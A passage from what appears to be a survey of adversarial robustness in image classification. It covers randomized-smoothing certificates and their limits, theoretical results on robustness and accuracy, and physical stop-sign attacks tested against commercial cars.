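where F is the probability the network gives the correct label and z₁ to zₘ are noise samples.

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy of an image and 0.001 on another. Reducing the second probability to 0.0001 raises the average loss by 1.15, although the model already misclassified that copy. The same change raises the loss of the average probability by only 0.001, so an attacker who maximises that loss will work on the first copy instead.

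During training, they ran PGD on this loss and updated the network on noisy versions of the resulting images. Certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, and from 22% to 38% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates.

This result is better evidence that training on new attacks helps than most of the earlier training experiments provide. Salman and colleagues used the same networks as Cohen and colleagues, with most of the same training settings, and judged the result by certificates instead of by an attack that the model might have learned to resist. However, their training needed more computation, and their attack was PGD with a better objective, not a new kind of search.

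Another approach, denoised smoothing, removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it, so the classifier needs no training on noisy images. The first version used specially trained denoisers and reached only 33% at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the denoisers with a publicly available diffusion model and retrained nothing.

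The two methods describe noise differently, but the conversion is simple. A diffusion model takes an input of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where x is the original image and z is noise with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by √α gives the original image plus noise of size σ = √((1 − α)/α), so the designer picks the α that matches the chosen σ. DiffPure, the uncertified purifier, usually removes noise in dozens of steps, but Carlini and colleagues use the model to estimate the clean image in one step, which is faster and made the classifier more accurate. They suggest that further steps only destroy information, because each one adds new noise.

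The table shows ImageNet results from their comparison. Clean accuracy is for the classifier used at radius 0.5.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 67.0% | 49.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial training for smoothing | 65.0% | 56.0% | 37.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| DRT, a training method from 2021 | 52.2% | 46.8% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
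| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 82.8% | 71.1% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The diffusion denoiser gained 14 points over the best earlier result at radius 0.5. Some of that gain probably comes from the classifier, which had 305 million weights and 88.6% accuracy without noise. The first two methods in the table used ResNet-50, a much smaller network. Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to a radius of 2, but DRT is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0.

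The diffusion denoiser is far behind at a radius of 3, which may be partly because too few samples were used. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, which limits the certified radius to about 3.2σ at 99.9% confidence. At σ = 1, an image can be certified at radius 3 only if at most three of the 10,000 copies (0.03%) get a different label. With 100,000 copies, the limit would be about 100 (0.1%).

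At a radius of 1, the diffusion denoiser certified 54.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt, the largest deterministic method. However, LipNeXt's certificates do not depend on sampling and take only one run of the network. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying takes 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. A certificate would take more than four hours if that is the time for each noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch.

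Denoisers sometimes add content that was not in the original picture. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify pictures where this has happened, and fine-tunes the classifier on a selection of denoised images. It reports the best certified accuracy of any denoised smoothing method at every radius tested. A further limitation is that a certificate covers only one image. For a classifier with two labels, *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) bounds the expected error on new images under any change within a certified radius. The bound depends partly on how much each layer can stretch its input, so the paper adds a training penalty that limits this stretching.

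### Cheaper certificates and uneven noise

Sampling takes too much computation for smoothing to be used in most practical systems. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. They replace the full certificate with a faster test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They use unlabelled images to choose the threshold so that, on average, the test approves a label changed by an attacker for at most 5% of future inputs.

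On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70.1% of images, whether or not the label was correct. The quick test, which uses 50 runs of the network to choose the label and one to test it, approved 56.1%. When Zargarbashi and colleagues ran the full procedure only on images that failed the quick test, they approved 72.4% with an average of 829 runs per image.

The 5% limit applies to the average error rate over images from the same source as the calibration set, not to any particular image or class. An attacker who can choose which image to alter might therefore succeed much more often. Ordinary smoothing, by contrast, limits the chance of a false certificate for each image separately.

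In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once instead of running it on noisy copies of the image. They use a linear approximation to estimate how noise would affect the network's scores, then draw samples from the resulting distribution. They report that certification takes nearly a tenth of the usual computation and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

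They also argue that their certificates remain valid, but this depends on how accurate the approximation is. The confidence bound accounts for error in sampling from the approximate distribution, but Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a lower bound on the real network's votes. Linear approximations work best for small changes, and smoothing noise is large. A tester could check the method by running ordinary smoothing on the same images and looking for cases where the real share of votes falls below the claimed bound.

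*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives each pixel value its own amount of noise, so that important parts of the picture can receive less. It reports relative improvements in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% at large radii. An improvement of that size would raise an accuracy of 10% to about 28%.

The certified region is then a stretched ball, wider in the directions with more noise and narrower in those with less. An attacker with an ordinary ℓ2 budget can choose the narrowest direction, so the direction with the least noise sets the guaranteed radius. A certificate for the whole region may therefore suggest much more protection than it gives against that attacker.

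### The high-dimension barrier

An ℓ2 certificate also protects against some ℓ∞ attacks. Changing each of d values by ε produces a total change of ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. The ℓ2 radius of 1.16 in the example therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.003, or 0.76/255.

Certifying the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Since the certified radius is capped at 3.8σ, σ would have to be at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

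CIFAR-10 images are small enough for the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ to be useful. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier and certified 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5, almost as many as the best deterministic method certified at 2/255 (66.04%). A budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. The best networks of Salman and colleagues certified 25% of images at 1.75, far fewer than the best deterministic method certified at 8/255 (40.39%).

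Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, but results from 2020 largely ruled this out for ℓ∞. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give a short proof for noise that is independent in each pixel value. Consider a classifier that adds up all d values and compares the total with a threshold. Much of the noise cancels out, so the total varies by only about σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the total by εd, so an ε of a few times σ/√d is enough to change the vote. A certificate based only on votes has to allow for this classifier, which limits the ℓ∞ radius to

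σ/(2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p) + 1/√q).

For the ImageNet example, with p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, this limit is about 2.3/255, so no independent noise distribution with σ = 0.5 can certify the usual budget of 4/255 at these values of p and q.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues prove a similar limit for noise of any kind. If the noise guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible classifier, its variance in at least 99% of the pixel values must grow in proportion to d, the number of pixel values. They conclude that smoothing can do little better than using Gaussian noise and dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d.

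Yang and colleagues' *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) identifies the best shape of noise for each kind of attack, called a Wulff crystal. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) credits Yang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues with first noting the barrier. It proposes adding the noise in a space with fewer dimensions, but its certificates are for ℓ2 changes.

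The barrier applies only to proofs that must hold for every classifier. A proof that uses the structure of a particular network can do better, as the deterministic results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show. Cohen and colleagues also point out that larger versions of a picture remain recognisable with more noise. If a picture is four times as wide and high, averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter. A classifier that could make full use of this would tolerate four times the noise, which would cancel the fourfold increase in √d and leave the ℓ∞ radius about the same.

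### False certificates and weak randomness

At 99.9% confidence, the sampling procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating an image's radius. A set of 10,000 certified images would include up to ten such errors on average. The risk is greater if an attacker can resubmit an image. If an image that should fail has a 0.1% chance of passing each time, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 1,000 attempts.

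Designers can reduce this risk without shrinking the certified radius much. With 100,000 copies, lowering the chance of error to one in a million reduces the largest radius that can be certified from 3.8σ to about 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy changed little when they varied the confidence level.

The calculation also assumes that the noise is truly random, but computers usually produce noise with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. An attacker who knows the seed can predict every noisy copy and search for an image that wins the vote on those copies, even if it would lose on others. The confidence bound doesn't cover this case, because the attacker chose the image after learning the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues rule out this attack in their threat model by requiring new noise for every query, which the attacker cannot know in advance. A random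 number generator that is hard to predict meets this requirement, as long as nobody fixes the seed to make results repeatable.

A faulty or sabotaged generator can also produce the wrong amount of noise. If the formula uses σ = 0.5 but the real standard deviation is 0.4, a vote of 99% appears to give a radius of 1.16 when the correct figure is 0.93. The classifier would also seem more accurate than it should, since less noise makes the pictures easier to label. Accuracy tests would therefore not reveal the fault, but a direct check of the noise would.

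### Valid certificates on wrong answers

A person may not notice a change much larger than the certified radius. For example, darkening every value in an ImageNet photograph by 5% of its range is a change of ℓ2 length 19, more than six times the largest radius in the ImageNet table. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) used changes of this kind to produce images that get both a wrong label and a certificate.

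Their Shadow Attack has no fixed budget. It maximises

L − λ₁C − λ₂T − λ₃D,

where L rewards a confident vote for a wrong label, averaged over noisy copies of the image. The other terms penalise a large average change in colour (C), rough changes between neighbouring pixels (T) and different changes to the red, green and blue values (D). The attack therefore tends to add smooth patches of light and shadow, which are large in ℓ2 distance but easy to overlook. In one case, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled a black swan a hook and issued a large certificate.

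Whenever the smoothed classifier did not abstain on the original image, the attack found an altered version that the classifier mislabelled. The table compares the average certified radius of natural and altered images.

| Dataset and noise | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
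| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images had larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this was true only at σ = 0.25, and the difference was small. They tried just ten wrong labels for each ImageNet photograph, so a more thorough attack might find larger radii.

None of this contradicts Cohen and colleagues' theorem. The certificate for the altered swan correctly guarantees that every image within the stated distance of it also gets the label "hook". The original photograph lies further away, so the certificate doesn't cover it. Published figures for certified accuracy also remain valid, because researchers calculate them around unaltered test images whose correct labels they know.

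The attack matters when a working system relies on certificates, because the operator has only the submitted image and cannot tell whether it has been altered. If the system trusts any label with a radius of at least 0.3, for example, many altered images will pass. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the same point and adds that a wrong label with a radius of zero would probably attract attention, so an attacker has good reason to aim for a larger one. A certificate shows that the submitted image is not a small alteration of one the model labels differently, but it does not show that the label is right.

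## Theory: what can be proved about robustness in general

An attack tests one model and a certificate covers one image, but theorists have tried to prove statements about every possible classifier for a problem. They can do this only for problems simple enough to describe in a few formulas, so a theorem's value for vision depends on how closely photographs resemble the simplified data assumed in its proof.

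### How much data a robust classifier needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem with two classes, +1 and −1, in which every input is a list of d numbers. Class +1 has a centre θ, whose entries have a typical size of 1, and class −1 has the centre −θ. Each example is its class's centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. The learner sees n labelled examples but does not know θ.

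Suppose d is 10,000 and σ is 5, so the noise in each entry is five times as large as the signal. A single example x with label y is still enough to build an accurate linear classifier whose weights are y · x. For a new example of class +1, the signals add up to a score of about 10,000. The noise mostly cancels, typically moving the score by only about 2,600, which is too little to change its sign.

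An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower that score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 41,000. A budget of 0.25 therefore removes about 10,000 from the score, and the classifier is wrong about half the time. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks and the sum falls to about 12,000. The attack then removes only about 3,000, and the classifier is almost always right.

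Schmidt and colleagues let the noise level σ grow as the fourth root of the input dimension d. One example is then enough for clean accuracy, while robustness at larger perturbation budgets ε takes a constant times ε²√d examples. They also prove that no learning method can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples the expected robust error is close to one half. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, which at a fixed budget would multiply the data requirement by about seven.

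The proof relies on one change that works against every learning method. The attacker calculates the best estimate of θ from the n examples, then subtracts it from new examples of class +1 and adds it to new examples of class −1. Given only the training data, the two classes now look the same, so no classifier can do better than chance. When there are few examples, the best estimate stays close to zero and the change fits within the budget. The attacker doesn't need to see the model, which is also one possible explanation of why adversarial examples transfer.

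The amount of data needed for robustness depends heavily on the shape of the data, and photographs of cats do not form a round cloud around one average cat. Schmidt and colleagues show this dependence with a second problem, in which every entry is either −1 or +1. Rounding each entry to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough for robustness. MNIST is close to this case, and a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of digits needed to train a robust network. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

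The experiments on colour images fit the main theorem. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving long before robust accuracy did.

The extra images may not need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does, and train the stability part on unlabelled images. But a larger training set can also widen the performance gap between a robust model and an ordinary one, according to a proof by Chen and colleagues cited in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020).

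### A problem where accuracy and robustness conflict

In Schmidt and colleagues' problem, a learner with enough data gets both accuracy and robustness. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which no amount of data is enough to get both. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals the label 95% of the time. Each of d other features is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, shifted towards the label by a small amount η.

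With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes the sign of their average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same budget cannot change the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

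No combination of the features avoids this conflict. If x₁ is right with probability p, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p),

which is 19δ for p = 0.95. The bound follows from counting cases. On 5% of ordinary inputs, x₁ is wrong and usually contradicts the average of the weak features. Following x₁ on those inputs is a mistake, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow it on at most a fifth of them. After the attack, the 95% of inputs with a correct x₁ look just like those contradictory ones. The classifier follows x₁ on at most a fifth of these too, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

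Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, in this problem, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both.

The theorem applies to images only if the features that survive an attack are sometimes wrong and many weakly predictive features together supply the missing accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found some signs of this in MNIST. A linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, and including more of these pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the whole dataset. This pattern matches the theorem, although poor training methods could also produce it.

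### Whether image classes are far enough apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in image data. If two images with different labels are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the same image, and no classifier can classify both correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes.

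| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Twice the budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |

Every distance is more than 2ε once a handful of duplicate or very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which contains only some of ImageNet's classes. The MNIST distances would also be more than 2ε at the usual budget of ε = 0.3.

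Yang and colleagues prove that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to all changes smaller than r. It gives each input the label of the nearest class. An image altered by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class. The classifier's scores also change slowly near the data, so robustness doesn't require an irregular function.

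This classifier needs the distance to every possible picture of a cat, not just those in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite samples, and that their conclusion extends to all images only if those samples represent the full range of each class. That is a large assumption. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem with 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes typically differ by more than 1 in nearly half their entries, while the attacker can change each entry by at most 0.06. A sample from that problem would pass the separation test, yet accuracy and robustness provably conflict there. The measurements therefore show only that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on the particular images in these datasets.

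Human vision is evidence that an accurate and robust classifier is possible, because small changes to the pixels hardly affect people's answers. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this argument but warns that such a classifier may be impossible to learn from the available data. It describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists. A perfectly accurate one is also easy to learn, because a single input value gives away the label, but neither fact guarantees that anyone can learn the robust one. Tsipras and colleagues note that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use faint clues that people ignore.

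Yang and colleagues blame training methods for the loss of accuracy seen in practice. The three most robust methods they tested, including adversarial training and TRADES, did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and improved its accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

### Non-robust features

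*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) builds a general account of adversarial examples from the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' problem. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of −1 or +1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the allowed change δ to each image that makes y · f(x + δ) as small as possible. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, x₁ is robust and the weak features are useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both kinds, so on this account an adversarial example reverses useful features that people can't see.

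To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled.

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another label, such as "cat".
2. Use an attack to alter the dog slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Save the altered picture with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

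| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, one fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the attack had exploited only meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should have scored no better than guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The most convincing evidence comes from the fixed labels. When every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs cats, which lowers its test score. The new network's 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from clues that the attack added.

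Ilyas and colleagues also produced training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was somewhat robust, whereas one trained on images made in the same way from an ordinary network had almost no robustness. They conclude that vulnerability comes partly from the data. In another experiment, network designs that learned more from the mislabelled images were also easier to fool with attacks transferred from the original network, which is expected if the designs share non-robust features.

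Critics soon showed that the account is incomplete. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them cannot learn to classify real images. Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause. Gabriel Goh found that randomly relabelled images still contain a little information in their robust features, which could explain a small part of the 63.3%. He also pointed out that the formal definition counts a mixture of a robust feature and useless noise as a non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a network trained on such mixtures would not have done well on real images.

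*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a rival cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. If this is the main cause, a different network could be less vulnerable without giving up any useful information in the data.

A classifier can be both accurate and robust even when the data contain non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues give a simple two-class problem in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust. Their account is therefore compatible with Yang and colleagues' claim about image data.

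### Turning a detector into a classifier

Detecting an attack seems easier than classifying the attacked image correctly, and designers kept proposing detectors even after Carlini and Wagner had broken ten of them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels an image x, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance ε of x. It can then serve as a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust within ε/2:

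1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 for any image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image x lies within ε/2 of the attacked image and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly. The argument works for any measure of distance and resembles one from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

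The theorem doesn't provide a usable defence because of the second step: for a neural network, nobody knows a practical way to guarantee finding an accepted image whenever one exists. Tramèr argues that the theorem is still a good way to test claims about a detector, because the construction needs no more training data than the detector, and data seems to limit robustness more than computation does. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255. At the time, the best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79%.

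Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Other researchers had already broken many of the 12. Like the grey-image bound, the test gives a reviewer grounds to doubt a paper without running an attack, but it doesn't show where the fault is. It also extends some limits on classifiers to detectors. If no classifier for a problem can be both accurate and robust within ε, then no detector can be both accurate and robust within 2ε.

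Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detection, in which the defender only judges the model's answers, with mitigation, in which the defender computes new ones. The trainer publishes a model, the attacker submits inputs of any kind, and the defender responds. A detector must raise a flag whenever the model's answers are wrong, while a mitigating defender must either give correct answers or raise a flag. Neither may flag ordinary inputs often.

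For classification, they prove that a detector exists exactly when a mitigating defender does, and that each can be converted efficiently into the other. A detector counts as a mitigating defender if it passes on the model's answer with its flag. A mitigating defender becomes a detector if it compares its new answer with the model's and raises a flag when they differ. Each input has only one correct label, so if the new answer is right and the model's differs, the model must be wrong. This result has no distance limit and avoids Tramèr's impractical search. However, it doesn't produce a classifier that always answers, because the mitigating defender may still raise a flag.

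The equivalence between detection and mitigation fails for tasks such as generating text, where two different answers may both be right. Under standard but strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which a defender can mitigate attacks but not detect them. Each question has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to it is itself a harder question. The attacker repeatedly feeds the model's answers back to it until they become too hard for the model. Encryption hides the difficulty, so no detector can recognise these hard questions. If the model learned from K examples, the defender needs only about √K fresh examples to answer the hard questions. The task is artificial, but it shows that a proof about classifiers may not hold for systems that generate text or images.

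### Theory against the experiments

The theorem about data agrees well with results since 2018. Robust overfitting is the failure one would expect from it, and extra images have raised robust accuracy more than new training attacks have. Gains from generated images are harder to reconcile with the theorem, which limits what any method can learn from a given set of examples. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images adds no new information about the classes, so if its images improved robustness, that would mean earlier methods had not reached the limit.

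The trade-off theorem is harder to test. Robust networks still lose clean accuracy, as the theorem allows, but Wu and colleagues raised clean and robust accuracy together by adding generated images, so gains in robustness don't always reduce clean accuracy. The two could still conflict at higher accuracies than anyone has reached, because the theorem limits only the best possible combination of the two.

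Evidence on transfer fits the account of non-robust features poorly. Adversarially trained networks should rely less on these features, so attacks computed on these networks should transfer less well. Awad and colleagues found that they transferred better on ImageNet, though the study's unusually large perturbation budget may have let the attacks alter robust features too.

Attacks cannot show whether an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs, because each successful attack rules out only one model. They also cannot show how many images the best possible learner would need, because a broken model may have had enough data but a poor training method.

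A later version of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper proves that every learnable classification task falls into at least one of two groups. In the first, a single attack fools every defender that has at most about the square root of the attacker's computing resources, and those defenders cannot tell its inputs from natural ones. In the second, a defence exists with a similar advantage over attackers. The proof does not establish which group photo classification belongs to. Even an attack that broke every published defence would not settle the question, because the theorem also covers defences nobody has designed.

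## Deployed systems, incidents and surveys of practitioners

In the usual laboratory test, an attacker receives a random test image and may change every pixel by a tiny amount. An attacker of a deployed vision system has more freedom in some ways and less in others. For example, a vandal can cover half a road sign with tape but cannot set the pixel values in a passing car's camera.

### Stickers on a stop sign

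A physical attack has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. A camera may not register very small changes, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed an attack for these conditions and called it Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). It minimises

λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*).

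Here δ is the change to the sign, and the mask M confines it to areas shaped like stickers. The first term keeps the change small, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. J is the loss of the classifier f for y*, the label the attacker wants. The average is over many pictures xᵢ of the sign, some photographed under different conditions and some altered by computer. Tᵢ moves the stickers to match each view. Averaging over views serves the same purpose as averaging over random draws in expectation over transformation (EOT).

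Eykholt and colleagues built two road-sign classifiers and attacked them with full knowledge of their weights. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make the classifiers read it as a speed limit sign. The table shows how often this worked.

| Test | Classifier for US signs | Classifier for mainly German signs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from 15 positions | 100% | 80% |
| Video frames from a moving car | 84.8% | 87.5% |

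Some of these successes were narrow. From five feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, the US classifier assigned a probability of 37% to "speed limit 45" and 31% to "stop". A second design, which imitated graffiti, worked from only 10 of the 15 positions.

Fooling the classifiers in these tests was also easier than attacking a car, because the researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it. When they cropped at random but kept most of the sign, the stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other. The classifiers still gave a wrong label in at least 90% of cases.

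A car needs an object detector to find a sign before it can read it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that the detectors of the time resisted such attacks. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their RP2 attack had since fooled the YOLO detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions.

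### Four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such results carry over to cars on sale to the public. They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs. They chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector and had already transferred between research models in physical tests. They computed each attack on two public detectors, giving 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. For each combination, a driver approached the altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

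| Attack | Transfer success its designers reported | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both against the stop sign on the same car, the attack worked on all three approaches. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the best published record, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars.

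Errors in rebuilding the attacks probably do not explain this. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild them because the designers had not released their code. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were computed against.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work whenever the car might recognise it. Suppose a car has six independent chances to detect the sign, and the attack has an 80% chance of succeeding each time. The attack succeeds on average at 80% of the distances tested, but it hides the sign for the whole approach only 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

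The team recalculated the three attacks' success on six research models as if those models had this kind of memory. Average transfer success fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the result on the cars. Even when the attacker knew the model's weights, RP2's success fell from 56.8% to 6.6%.

However, memory does not explain the differences between the cars. The car without it resisted every stop sign attack, while the car that the attacks fooled did remember stop signs. The detectors inside the cars may differ too much from the public ones. Wang and colleagues could not examine these detectors, and they call memory only a potential factor.

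Memory also makes the opposite attack easier, because a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If a fake sign had six independent chances, each with a 20% success rate, the car would accept it 74% of the time. In the recalculation for SIB, transfer attacks that made a sign appear succeeded 64.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for those that hid one. The team did not test fake signs on the commercial cars, so the low figure of 6.67% does not measure that threat.

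Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. They also drove only on sunny afternoons. More importantly, none of the attacks was adaptive. Researchers do not accept a published defence as robust just because attacks computed on other models fail against it, and the same caution applies to the cars. The study shows that published attacks are unreliable against commercial cars, but an attacker who bought one of these cars and experimented on it might do better.

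### The case against small budgets

A vandal who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. This needs no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use this example to argue that most defence papers study a game unrelated to any real security problem. They classify attackers by what they are free to submit:

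- a change that nobody could notice;
- any change that preserves the content of a particular picture;
- anything that looks like a normal input;
- anything that carries a required content, such as an advertisement;
- anything at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes real or plausible attackers for every category of attack except the one in which changes to an image must be imperceptible, which is the closest to the rules of most defence papers. People who stream a boxing match illegally, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind the visible change. Spammers compose images from scratch to evade filters, so there is no original picture to compare them with. A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can show it anything.

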